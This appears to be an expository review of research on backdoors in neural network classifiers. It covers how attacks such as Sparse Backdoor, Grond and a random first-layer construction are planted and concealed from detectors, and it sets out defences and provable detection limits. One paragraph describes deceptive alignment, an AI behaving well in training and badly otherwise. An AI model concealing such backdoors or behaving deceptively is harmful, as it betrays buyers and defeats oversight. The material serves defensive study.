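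The table also points to a problem with the theorem's assumption that all signals of smaller order than its bound are hard to detect. In every row, the top-eigenvalue test succeeds at a lower θ than the bound. In the first row, for example, θ = 10 is just below the bound of 10.5. The k coordinates then have a variance of 1.31, which is easy to miss because the largest of 1,024 estimates from pure noise would be about 1.6. But the top eigenvalue would be about 28.6, compared with 25 for noise, and the test would usually detect the difference. At k = √d, the bound exceeds the top-eigenvalue threshold by a factor of √(log d), so the assumption can't be right at that value of k. The conflict disappears in wide enough layers if k grows more slowly than √d. In either case, an attacker has to stay below both the bound and the top-eigenvalue threshold.

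### The signals in the experiments

An appendix to the paper gives the ratio θ/k for each network, from which θ follows. The other figures here again ignore constant factors.

| Network | d | k | t | θ in the experiments | Theorem's bound | Top-eigenvalue threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 4,096 | 32 | 39 | 4,100–16,400 | 15 | 10 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 22 | 10 | 9,200–25,600 | 17 | 7 |
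| ViT | 384 | 19 | 10 | 6,400–12,500 | 15 | 6 |

Choudhary and colleagues set k to √d rounded down, but list 32 for the ConvNet instead of 64. Using 64 would double both θ and the theorem's bound, so the comparison would not change. With traffic signs, ResNet-18 and the ViT have 43 output columns to modify instead of ten, which lowers both limits further.

The signals are at least 270 times the theorem's bound and at least 400 times the top-eigenvalue threshold. No plausible constant factor could close a gap this large, so the theorem doesn't protect the models that Choudhary and colleagues tested.

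They argue that the values are compatible with the theorem because θ/k does not increase systematically with d across the three networks. But if θ/k is constant, with k = √d and a fixed number of columns, θ and the top-eigenvalue threshold both grow in proportion to √d, so the signal would remain hundreds of times too strong at any width.

A defender who had the original ResNet-18 could detect the change without computing eigenvalues, by measuring how far each column had moved. The noise changes each modified column by a squared length of about 512τ², while the sparse component adds at least 9,200τ² on average. A defender without the original can't isolate the change this way, because the natural weights obscure it. Some other test of the weights might work, but the experiments did not address this.

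A defender can also detect the backdoor by measuring accuracy. This test is efficient, so a backdoored model that was indistinguishable from the reference model would have nearly the same accuracy. On everyday pictures, the reference ResNet-18 averaged 86.8%, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points across seeds, and the backdoored one averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3. If both follow a normal distribution, rejecting every model below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored models and reject well under 1% of the reference models. The difference between these rates, called the advantage, is more than 0.9, far above what the three published detectors achieved. However, the defender has to know what accuracy to expect, and the test would be much less effective on the ViT, which lost only 0.2 points.

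An attacker could try to meet the condition by adding more noise or by weakening the sparse component, which would make the trigger less effective. Noise alone would have to be about 36 times as strong as in the experiments to bring the weakest ResNet-18 signal down to the top-eigenvalue threshold. The noise in the experiments moved no score by more than about 0.25 on 99% of images. At 36 times the strength, that limit would be about 9, while the winning label leads by about 7 on average. Noise strong enough to hide this backdoor would probably ruin many of the model's predictions. Choudhary and colleagues did not measure how well the attack works with a signal weak enough to hide.

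The ViT lost the least accuracy although its modified layer was the narrowest of the three, so the results don't show that wider layers reduce the accuracy lost to concealment. The ViT also had the largest margins, averaging about 12 on everyday pictures, compared with 3.7 for the ConvNet. The modified layers narrow from 4,096 to 384 between the ConvNet and the ViT, yet Choudhary and colleagues consider the growth in margins consistent with their theory, in which wider layers make the noise easier to tolerate. A better explanation is that a well-trained network can be changed more without affecting its predictions.

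### Whether a noised model is a fair comparison

In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that the reference model is a trained model with added noise, which ordinary training doesn't produce. Choudhary and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that any sound detector must accept a model that makes the same predictions as a clean one, but a detector that flags their backdoored models must also flag the clean reference models at a similar rate. This argument doesn't depend on whether the reference models occur naturally.

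The reply is valid for a detector that has to be right about every model anyone could build, but most buyers only need one that makes few mistakes on the models people actually publish. Honest developers have little reason to add Gaussian noise to a few columns of a finished classifier, so a detector could treat such noise as suspicious. It would wrongly reject the reference models, but this would matter little to the buyer because hardly anyone would submit one.

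This matters most when the original model is public, because a defender can subtract it from the released model. An honest copy would match the original exactly, while a Sparse Backdoor model would show the added noise. The proof allows for a tester who knows the original weights, since they don't help distinguish noise alone from noise plus a sparse component. But a defender can reject a model for having unexplained noise without determining whether it also contains a sparse component. Attackers are therefore better off training the original model themselves and never releasing it.

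Eggen and colleagues also object that the proof relies on ReLU units, which many modern networks have replaced with smoother alternatives. This is a smaller problem, because ReLU matters mainly for showing that the signal passes from one layer to the next, and in ResNet-18 and the ViT the attack modified only the final layer.

### Traces in the weights

A defender without the original model can still look for signs that a few units respond too strongly to something. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 existing attacks against 17 defences, and measured how much adding the trigger to an image changed the output of each of 512 units on average. In the backdoored models, some units changed far more than they did in clean ones, even when the attack made the trigger invisible or kept triggered images from standing out in the network's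 internal features.

A defender can't take this measurement without the trigger, but can prune suspicious units or fine-tune the model. On everyday pictures, each of the 12 attacks failed against at least one defence of this kind. The most effective was FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that corrects unusually large weights, which reduced the success of every attack to 24% or less. One of the attacks inserts a path of one unit per layer directly into a finished model. Four pruning methods reduced its success from 100% to 5% on average, and the model lost only 0.6 points of accuracy.

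These defences were less reliable on a harder task. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, three of eight attacks still succeeded at least 76% of the time after FT-SAM.

Xu, Liu and colleagues then designed Grond, an attack that evens out conspicuous weights during training so that the backdoor spreads over many units. On everyday pictures, without any defence, the model's accuracy was 93.4% and the attack's success rate was 98.0%. The success rate averaged 91.7% after the four pruning methods and 93.4% after five kinds of fine-tuning. The researchers report that Grond also evaded five detectors, including the three that Choudhary and colleagues used. Grond has not been proven undetectable, so a new test might still detect it, but its success shows that the earlier defences depended on the backdoor being concentrated in a few units.

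Choudhary and colleagues tested Sparse Backdoor only against plain fine-tuning, not against pruning or FT-SAM. Their attack adds a large component to a small number of columns. FT-SAM targets large weights, so it might remove that component more consistently than plain fine-tuning does.

### Directions that the network already uses

Eggen and colleagues tried to build a backdoor from a feature the network already has. A classifier that can tell deer from horses must have an internal direction along which the two differ. Their attack estimates such a direction for one pair of classes, increases the variance of a layer's weights along a sparse version of it, and then merges that layer into the output layer. A trigger pushes images of the first class along this direction until the model assigns them to the second.

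Eggen and colleagues tested 16 pairs of classes on ResNet-18 and a ViT, using everyday pictures and three sets of medical images. The attacks succeeded 85% to 100% of the time. Accuracy fell by at most 3 points on the ViT but by up to 9 on ResNet-18, although they describe the loss as minimal. Neural Cleanse missed all 16 backdoors. Each backdoor works only on images from a single class, and standard Neural Cleanse doesn't search for such triggers.

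The same triggers often worked on the clean models too. Their success rate on those models ranged from 0% to 96%. It was at least 80% for five of the 16 pairs, and in those five the planted change added no more than 11 percentage points. These comparisons probably understate how vulnerable the clean models are, because the attackers had optimised each trigger for the backdoored model. Eggen and colleagues take this as evidence that every trained network contains channels that an attacker only has to find. The result also means that some of these backdoors are hard to detect because the planted change adds little to a weakness the network already had.

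Eggen and colleagues conjecture that no practical test can detect their backdoor, but they acknowledge that they have no proof. They also can't say how small θ has to be. The conjecture concerns a defender who knows θ and can estimate the direction, but who has no clean model and can't train one. This defender can easily measure the variance along the suspected direction, but has difficulty telling whether it is abnormal, because honest training also produces directions with unusually high variance.

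The defender therefore faces a different problem in each attack. With Sparse Backdoor, the defender knows what the noise should look like but not which direction to check. In the attack by Eggen and colleagues, the direction is roughly known, but the defender has no baseline for what an honest network would show there. More computing power wouldn't provide that baseline, but a collection of honestly trained models might.

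## A backdoored first layer that is statistically close to an honest one

The proof for Sparse Backdoor compares the backdoored model with a noised one that ordinary training doesn't produce, and it covers only testers with limited computing power. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published a construction that avoids both restrictions. Its clean models have an ordinary Gaussian first layer, and even a tester with unlimited computing power can barely tell them from backdoored ones. But it applies to fewer networks and gives the attacker less useful control.

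### Moving an input without moving the output

The networks must meet three constraints. The first layer multiplies an input of n numbers by a random m × n Gaussian matrix A, where m is much smaller than n, and training never changes A. The later layers are bi-Lipschitz, meaning they stretch or shrink the distance between any two points only within fixed limits. The inputs are integers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

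The backdoor key is a secret vector z with n entries, each 1 or −1, that is nearly orthogonal to every row of A, so Az is almost zero. The owner adds z to any input x. Because A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the later layers receive almost the same numbers as they would for x, and the output hardly changes.

For example, suppose A has the single row (0.9, −0.4, 0.7, 1.2) and z is (1, 1, 1, −1). The input (5, 2, 7, 3) gives 4.5 − 0.8 + 4.9 + 3.6 = 12.2. Adding z to the input gives (6, 3, 8, 2), which produces 5.4 − 1.2 + 5.6 + 2.4 = 12.2. The later layers receive the same value in both cases, so the network's output is the same for both inputs.

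Bogdanov and colleagues call such pairs invariance-based adversarial examples. They are the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples, because a large change to the input barely changes the output. The stricter definition in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) also requires that a person would put the two inputs in different classes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives the example of a handwritten 8 that an algorithm alters until people read it as another digit.

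The new backdoor doesn't do this. Its key is a random pattern of ones and minus ones, so adding it to a photograph of a boot produces a grainy photograph of the same boot, and a good classifier should give both the same label. The owner can't choose the output either, because x + z gets the same output as x. The bank's dishonest supplier could not use this backdoor to get a rejected loan application approved, unless the applicant also had an acceptable application that differed from it by z.

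The backdoor would matter more in a system that uses the network's output as a fingerprint, for example to check whether two files are the same. The backdoor's owner could produce a different file with almost the same fingerprint. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that attackers could cause false positives and false negatives in sensitive systems, but they don't give a worked example.

### What an outsider can find

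A matrix with fewer rows than columns always maps some nonzero vectors exactly to zero, and anyone can find one by solving linear equations. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* that the inputs have to be both bounded and whole numbers to stop this. Without the whole-number requirement, an outsider could scale the solution down to fit the bound, and without the bound, they could scale it up until rounding made little difference.

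With both constraints, much better vectors exist than anyone knows how to find. An honest matrix typically maps a sign vector to a vector of length about √(mn). For some sign vectors, the output is shorter than this by a factor of about 2^(n/m), but the best known efficient algorithms only achieve a factor of about √(n/m). For m = 100 and n = 10,000, these factors are 2^100 and 10. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, showed that finding very good sign vectors is hard if worst-case lattice problems are hard. In this example, the lattice proofs rule out efficient algorithms that achieve a factor much above 100, under that assumption, but they leave open whether an algorithm could improve on the known factor of 10.

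This gap gives the backdoor its strength, the ratio between the smallest output change that an efficient outsider can achieve and the change the owner can achieve. The strength was below 1 for the CLWE backdoor. Here it is at least of order

2^(n/m) / √(nm)

divided by the distortion of the later layers, the ratio between the most and the least that they stretch distances. That distortion can be large. Leaky ReLU, a common unit that passes positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01, can add a factor of 100 per layer. With m = 100 and n = 10,000, the guaranteed strength would fall below 1 at 14 layers, if constants are ignored and the weight matrices themselves add no distortion.

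### Why the matrix looks honest

Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. For densities ρ₀ and ρ₁, it is

d_TV = ½ ∫ |ρ₁(A) − ρ₀(A)| dA

The statistical distance between the distributions of backdoored and honest first layers equals the largest advantage any test can have in telling them apart, however long it runs. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if this distance shrinks to zero as the model grows. Quantum computers and future algorithms cannot weaken this guarantee.

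To plant the backdoor, the trainer first picks z at random and then draws Gaussian rows subject to the condition that each is nearly orthogonal to z. This doesn't produce exactly the honest distribution. Let N(A) be the number of sign vectors that are nearly orthogonal to every row of A. The trainer could have arrived at the same matrix by starting from any of these N(A) vectors, so a matrix with twice as many is twice as likely to come up:

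ρ₁(A) = ρ₀(A) × N(A) / E[N]

where E[N] is the average over honest matrices. Suppose that half of all honest matrices had 90 such vectors and the other half had 110. A backdoored matrix would then come from the second half 55% of the time instead of 50%. The best possible test would flag every matrix with 110 vectors, and its advantage would be 0.05.

The proof therefore has to show that N(A) is nearly the same for almost all honest matrices. The total variation distance is half the average size of N/E[N] − 1, which can't exceed half its standard deviation:

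d_TV ≤ ½ √(E[N²]/E[N]² − 1)

E[N²] is the expected number of pairs of sign vectors that both meet the condition. Let ρ be the overlap between the two vectors, defined as their inner product divided by n. If one vector is nearly orthogonal to a row, the chance that the other is too rises by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − ρ²), or about 1 + ρ²/2 when the overlap is small. Over m rows, the factor becomes about 1 + mρ²/2. For two random sign vectors, ρ² averages 1/n, so the ratio E[N²]/E[N]² exceeds 1 by about m/(2n), and the statistical distance is of order √(m/n). Allowing for rare pairs with a large overlap adds a logarithmic factor to the proven bound.

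This works only if honest matrices also contain suitable sign vectors. The trainer can make z more nearly orthogonal to the rows by a factor of up to about 2^(n/m). Beyond that, honest matrices usually have no vector as good. Within that limit, a tester can't identify a backdoored model by the presence of such a vector, because an exhaustive search would find similar ones in a clean model too, and the only difference is that the dishonest trainer already knows one.

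### A test that nearly reaches the limit

Bogdanov and colleagues also found an efficient test whose advantage is of order √(m/n), which shows that their bound is tight up to the logarithm. The test sums the squares of the entries of A. In an honest matrix, each row contributes 1 on average in every direction, so the expected total is mn. A backdoored row contributes almost nothing in the direction of z, which lowers the expected total by about m.

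For m = 100 and n = 10,000, the total averages 1,000,000 for clean matrices and 999,900 for backdoored ones, with a standard deviation of about 1,414 in both cases. A tester who flags every matrix with a total below 999,950 would flag 51.4% of backdoored models and 48.6% of clean ones. The table gives approximate figures for two input sizes. The third and fifth columns ignore constants and logarithms, and the fourth uses a normal approximation to the test.

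| m | n | Order of the distance, √(m/n) | Advantage of the sum-of-squares test | Strength term, 2^(n/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.028 | 2^100 |
| 100 | 40,000 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 2^400 |

A larger input therefore helps the attacker in both ways. Quadrupling its length halves the distance and raises the strength term to the fourth power. Sparse Backdoor's experiments showed no comparable benefit from width.

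An alarm from the test would hardly change an auditor's opinion, since it raises the odds of a backdoor by only about 6%. But the test's advantage is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and an auditor could average the results over many models from the same vendor. At the smaller size, averaging over about 2,200 of a vendor's models would catch 95% of vendors that plant a fresh backdoor in every model they sell, with a 5% false positive rate.

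Hiding this backdoor barely reduces accuracy. If the statistical distance is ε, the probability that a model passes any given accuracy test changes by at most ε, so measuring accuracy can't expose the backdoor, although it would have exposed many of the Sparse Backdoor models.

The strength figures depend on much more precise arithmetic than neural networks normally use. Single-precision numbers carry about seven decimal digits, so rounding errors in an ordinary computation would be far larger than a difference of 2^−100. The owner would still have an advantage, but a far smaller one than the table shows.

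### Boots and other small experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, which contains 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels. Their network had a frozen first layer of 256 rows and 784 columns and produced an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the picture. They didn't train a classifier directly because its last layer would have only ten outputs, and a layer that compresses its input can map distant points to the same output, which breaks the second constraint.

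A simple linear classifier applied to the embeddings reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Adding a scaled-up version of z made the effect larger, and making the pictures greyer kept every pixel within the permitted range. This reduced accuracy to about 86.5%. In one example, the embedding of an ankle boot was much closer to that of its backdoored version than to that of another ankle boot.

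The theorem guarantees little for a network of this shape. √(256/784) is 0.57, so the bound on the distance is too weak to show that honest and planted matrices are statistically close, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave the actual distance to future work. The guaranteed strength is also below 1, since 2^(784/256) is about 8.4 and √(nm) is 448. For a closely related random matrix, *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron* (2021) proves the weaker property that no test's accuracy on both honest and planted matrices can approach 100% as the matrix grows with m/n fixed. A test could still do substantially better than guessing.

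A second experiment compared the planted vector with the vectors outsiders could find in matrices with 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows. The best of three algorithms found vectors whose outputs were about 200 to 400 million times as long as the planted vector's. But the planted vector was far closer to orthogonal to the matrix's rows than the theorem allows. By a rough calculation, the chance that an honest matrix with 10 rows contains a sign vector this close to orthogonal is less than one in 10^70, so a tester with unlimited computing power could detect the backdoor by searching for one. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical guarantee doesn't cover these matrices. They consider it plausible that efficient tests would still fail, but they have no proof.

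Bogdanov and colleagues give only weak evidence that the backdoor is hard to detect. A standard test found nothing unusual in the rows of a backdoored matrix, but it checked only whether the entries of each row looked Gaussian, not whether the rows shared a direction. A more relevant attack is LLL, an algorithm that finds short vectors in lattices and can recover z if the rows are too close to orthogonal to z. They ran LLL on matrices with up to 50 columns and expect rounding errors to defeat it on larger ones. But a tester can compute with more digits, and cryptanalysts use LLL and its stronger successors on much larger lattices.

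### The key as proof of ownership

A developer could also plant such a vector to prove later who trained the model. The developer reveals z, and anyone can run the model on z and on an input of all zeros. If the two outputs are almost identical, the person who supplied z must have known the key, because finding another such vector is infeasible. The check takes two queries and doesn't require the weights.

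Once z is public, anyone can present it. Bogdanov and colleagues propose to solve this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let the developer prove they know z without revealing it. They expect these proofs to be practical here because the check is simple.

They don't test whether the proof survives changes to the model. If someone added random noise a tenth as large as the weights to the first layer, multiplying the layer by z would give a vector about a tenth as long as multiplying it by a typical sign vector. At m = 100 and n = 10,000, an outsider can already do about that well with known algorithms. Storing the weights as 8-bit numbers would cause errors of around 1%, which would reduce the owner's advantage from astronomical to roughly tenfold, unless the trainer had planted the vector in the rounded weights. A thief could use such changes to erase the proof of ownership, and a cautious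 buyer could use them to weaken a malicious backdoor without first detecting it. Either would have to check how much accuracy the model lost.

### Which networks qualify

Bogdanov and colleagues cite precedents for each constraint separately but name no deployed network that meets all three. The closest match in purpose is the fixed layer in *Random Projection in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which shrinks very long inputs before an ordinary network processes them. But that layer is meant for sparse data, in which most entries are zero. Adding z would change every entry by 1 or −1, so anyone who looked at the input would notice. The 2018 paper also describes training the projection, which it says may improve performance.

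Some well-known image models also have a frozen random first layer. *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) found that training became more stable when the layer that processes small patches of the image stayed at its random starting values. But at the standard patch size, this layer has at least as many outputs as inputs, as *A Survey on Visual Transformer* (2020) points out, so it doesn't compress and the construction doesn't apply. Users may also unfreeze the layer, as *A Study on Self-Supervised Pretraining for Vision Problems in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2024) did when adapting such a model to medical images.

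Each constraint supports a different part of the proof, so a network that breaks one may still be at risk. Undetectability depends only on the frozen Gaussian layer. For the owner to use the backdoor, the later layers also must not magnify small differences too much. The requirement that they don't shrink distances is needed only to guarantee that outsiders can't find equally good pairs. An ordinary classifier with a compressing random first layer could therefore contain the same hidden vector, but outsiders might have easier ways to achieve the same effect.

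### Public randomness

The dishonest trainer departs from honest training only in drawing the first layer's weights, so the client could defend against the backdoor by supplying the random numbers, as with the Fourier-feature backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest having the trainer prove that it sampled honestly, or having several servers, at least one of them honest, generate the numbers jointly.

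A buyer can check a frozen first layer without the computationally demanding proof of honest training that such schemes involve. The trainer can publish a short seed and expand it into the matrix with a standard generator, and the buyer can run the same generator and compare the result with the model's first layer. Even choosing the seed would gain the trainer little, provided that the trainer didn't design the generator. For a vector z fixed in advance and m = 100 rows, the chance that a given seed makes every row's inner product with z less than 5% of its typical size is about one in 10^140, so trying many seeds is hopeless.

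This would prevent the attack with almost no extra work for honest trainers, though they would lose the built-in proof of ownership. It doesn't work if the trainer kept no seed, or for layers that training has changed, which the buyer can't regenerate without repeating the training.

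## Two settings in which the defender provably wins

A public seed helps only if the trainer agrees to use one before training starts. Two papers from 2024 show that a defender can sometimes also beat a backdoor already in the model, even one that no efficient test of the model can detect. In one, the defender waits for the triggered input and flags it. In the other, the defender corrects the model's answers without deciding whether the model has a backdoor. Both guarantees require strict conditions that large neural networks are far from meeting.

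### A game about a single input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe a game in which a model is a function that labels each n-bit input 0 or 1. Both sides know the class F of functions that the model can come from, such as all networks with a certain architecture. The game has five steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
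2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give x* a different label than f does, but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of the inputs in D.
4. The referee tosses a coin and hands the defender either f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects the input.

The defender gets a full description of the suspect function and can draw more inputs from D, but can label them only with that function. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defense method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

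Suppose each function in F outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others, and D is uniform over the roughly one million inputs of 20 bits. The attacker picks the function f that outputs 1 at some input a. The referee then draws x*, which is almost certainly not a, so f labels it 0. The only function in F that labels x* differently is the one that outputs 1 there. The defender can therefore reject whenever the model outputs 1 on the given input. This strategy fails only if the referee draws a, which happens about one time in a million.

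The defender's win depends on the attacker choosing f before seeing the trigger x*. If the attacker could choose f afterward, they could pick the f that outputs 1 only at x* and an f* that outputs 1 only at some other random input. The attacker would then be removing an unusual output at the trigger instead of adding one. Whether given the original function or the backdoored one, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 at a single random input, along with an unrelated input, and could only guess which function it was.

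### The VC dimension sets the limit

The answer for other classes depends on their Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number d of inputs that functions in the class can label in all 2^d possible ways. In the example above it is 1, because no function in that class labels two inputs 1. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can achieve a confidence of

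max(½, 1 − Θ(d · ε))

and no more, where Θ hides a constant factor. Their proof puts the best confidence between 1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, as long as these exceed ½. With d = 100 and a backdoor that changes one output in a million, the defender can win at least 99.85% of games, and no method can guarantee more than about 99.995%.

The defender wins by relearning the function from a sample that probably misses the backdoor. The defender draws m − 1 random inputs, labels them with the suspect model, and uses a method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 to predict the label of the input being checked. With correct labels, this method errs with probability at most d/m. If the model is backdoored, the sample might include an input on which f* and f disagree, but with m just above 1/(5ε) this happens with probability at most one in five. The defender repeats the procedure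 with fresh samples and takes a majority vote, which makes errors from this source negligible. If the majority disagrees with the model's own label, the defender rejects the input. The prediction method's own errors remain, and they make the defender lose at most 3d/m of the games, which is less than 15dε.

To show that no method can do much better, Christiano and colleagues describe an attacker who takes d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker gives all but one of these inputs probability ε and chooses f by labelling them at random. The backdoor flips the label of x*. The labels are still random after the flip, so the defender learns nothing from them. Once ε reaches 1/(d − 1), no defender can do better than guessing against this attacker.

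An appendix describes a defence that doesn't relearn the function. The defender draws one function at random from F and checks whether it and the suspect function give the input the same label. The more often a function disagrees with the suspect one, the less likely it is to be drawn. With a suitable starting distribution over F, this adds only a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender could approximate this for a neural network by adding random noise to the weights, which would take much less computation than training new models.

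### Limited computing power

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, so these results don't show what a practical defender can do. But if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from random examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead. Any efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable if ε is small enough.

The reverse doesn't hold, because a class can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose and the defender wins by accepting everything. They then add copies of these functions that each treat one input as a special case. This makes backdoors possible, but the defender can check the function's description to see whether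 the given input is the special one. These classes are artificial, and they leave open whether a natural class with the same properties exists.

A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the label. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves, inputs are uniformly random, and the defender wants to be right 99% of the time. The defender counts the different bits the tree checked on the way to the leaf and rejects the input if there were 17 or more.

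A leaf that depends on 17 bits receives one in 2^17 inputs, or fewer than one in 100,000. Even 1,000 such leaves together receive less than 1% of random inputs, so clean trees rarely cause a false alarm. In a backdoored tree, the leaf that x* reaches has to be deep. Any input that shares a leaf with x* in both the original and the backdoored tree gets different labels from the two trees. If both leaves were shallow, many inputs would share them with x*, and the trees would disagree too often. The argument works for ε below one in ten billion. The test takes about as long as running the tree once, whereas a learning algorithm would need many examples.

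Christiano and colleagues call a defence of this kind mechanistic, because it uses the way the model computed its answer. They would like more examples, but the obvious ones can fail. For a formula made of AND and OR gates, a defender might flag inputs that give some gate an unusual combination of values. Thomas Read found a formula that has a backdoor for a single input, yet every gate in it receives every combination on at least one in eight random inputs. The defender would first have to rewrite the formula in a simpler form, where the backdoor appears as a component that is almost never true.

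Some classes have no efficient defence. Christiano and colleagues prove this for general circuits of polynomial size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Their attacker obfuscates a function whose outputs look random, then flips the output only at the trigger x*. Even if given x*, an efficient defender can't do noticeably better than guessing. The attacker wins only because the defender's computing power is limited. A defender with unlimited computing power would nearly always win, because the VC dimension of a class can't exceed the number of bits needed to describe one of its functions, and here ε is only 2^−n.

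### Networks with billions of parameters

The same limit on the VC dimension gives a rough idea of what the theorem means for a large network. A network with seven billion 16-bit parameters takes up 112 billion bits, so its VC dimension is at most 112 billion. The theorem would then guarantee 99% confidence only if the backdoor changed at most about one output in 170 trillion.

Ordinary backdoors change far more than that. The *BadNets* road-sign detector was 0.7 percentage points less accurate than the honest one, so the two must disagree on at least roughly 0.7% of pictures. For an ε this large, the theorem guarantees a better result than guessing only if the VC dimension is 4 or less.

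The signature backdoor from 2022 comes closer to meeting the condition, because practically no ordinary input contains a valid signature. But to reach 99%, the defender of the seven-billion-parameter network would have to label more than 30 trillion inputs with the suspect model and then run an exponential-time algorithm on them. The guarantee also covers only triggers that come from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, which excludes signed inputs and stop signs with Post-it notes on them. A filter for unusual inputs might catch the Post-it note, but that would be a different defence, with no proof that it works.

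The theorem also leaves open the possibility that run-time detection works for large networks. The attacker in the proof starts from a model with random labels, which would have no practical use, and models of real tasks may be far easier to relearn than their VC dimension suggests. A defender could train a second network on the suspect model's answers to ordinary inputs and compare the two networks' outputs on every live input, but experiments are needed to find out whether this works.

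Christiano and colleagues study backdoors mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system could behave well when it finds signs that it is in training and badly otherwise. They point out that the analogy fails for the random trigger, because a deceptive system need not misbehave on an input chosen at random by someone else. They also distrust relearning as a remedy, because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive behaviour. This is one reason they are interested in mechanistic defences.

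### Correcting answers without looking for the backdoor

Fine-tuning can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody has found, but this isn't guaranteed, and some of the Sparse Backdoor attacks still succeeded more than 99% of the time after fine-tuning. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that another approach works for certain tasks. Two of them also worked on the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors.

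They start from an idea that computer scientists developed in the 1980s to correct faulty programs. Suppose that a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a user can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with many different values of u, the most common result is almost certainly right, even if the program always gets x + y itself wrong and the user doesn't know which inputs cause errors.

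A backdoored model resembles this program, because it is right on most inputs and wrong on those that the attacker has chosen. Suppose that the true answer is a linear function of n numbers, such as a price that rises by a fixed amount with each square metre, and that the attacker has corrupted the model's answer at x*. The defender draws a random point x, follows the straight line from x* through x, and picks a second point x′ on it. If the points lie at distances r and r′ from x*, the defender extrapolates from the model's two answers back to x*:

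estimate = (1 − λ) · f(x) + λ · f(x′), with λ = r/(r − r′)

This is exact for a linear function. In the following invented example, the true value at x* is 10, but the backdoored model returns 50. In the third pair, the defender has also picked another corrupted point, where the model returns 30 instead of 10.7.

| Pair | Distances from x* | Model's answers | λ | Estimate at x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
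| 1 | 0.5 and 0.9 | 12.0 and 13.6 | −1.25 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.8 and 0.6 | 8.4 and 8.8 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.4 and 0.7 | 10.4 and 30.0 | −1.33 | −15.7 |

The median of the three estimates is 10, the correct value. Their mean is 1.4, because a single bad pair can shift a mean by any amount the attacker chooses. The defender never queries the model at x*, so the 50 has no effect.

The hard part is choosing x′. The model is accurate on most random inputs, so x and x′ must each be uniformly random on their own. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that the defender should choose the distance r′ from x* with a probability density proportional to r′^(n−1), which favours points far from x*. Picking x′ uniformly along the line would select points near x* too often. In a 100-dimensional ball centred on x*, half of the points chosen that way would lie within half the radius, a region that contains only 2^−100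 of the ball's volume.

This also explains why adding a little noise to the input is a weaker defence. The noisy copies all lie close to x*, and an attacker targeting x* can corrupt that whole neighbourhood without noticeably lowering the model's accuracy, whereas corrupting most of the points on lines through x* would ruin its accuracy.

### Which tasks qualify

The guarantee for linear functions has strict conditions. Inputs must be uniformly distributed over a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. To get within δ of the right answer at every x*, the defender needs a model that is within δ/(20n) on at least 99% of inputs, where n is the number of features in each input. The true labels must be equally close to a linear function. For a house-price model with 1,000 features, guaranteeing an answer within $20,000 at x* would require a model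 that is nearly always within $1.

Extrapolation magnifies the errors. In pair 2 of the example, errors of 0.1 in the two answers could shift the estimate by 0.7. In many dimensions, random points tend to lie at nearly the same distance from x*, so λ is typically of order n. If the noise in the true labels is harmless and the defender has some trustworthy labelled examples, a refined method reduces the growth from order n to order n^0.9, an improvement of only about a factor of two at n = 1,000. The refined method also prevents the attacker from pushing the average estimate up or down, whereas the basic method lets the attacker choose where in the permitted range of ±δ the answer falls.

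The same approach works for polynomials of degree k, with k + 1 points on each line instead of two. The magnification is then of order (nk²)^k, which is 160,000 for a quadratic function of 100 inputs, ignoring constant factors.

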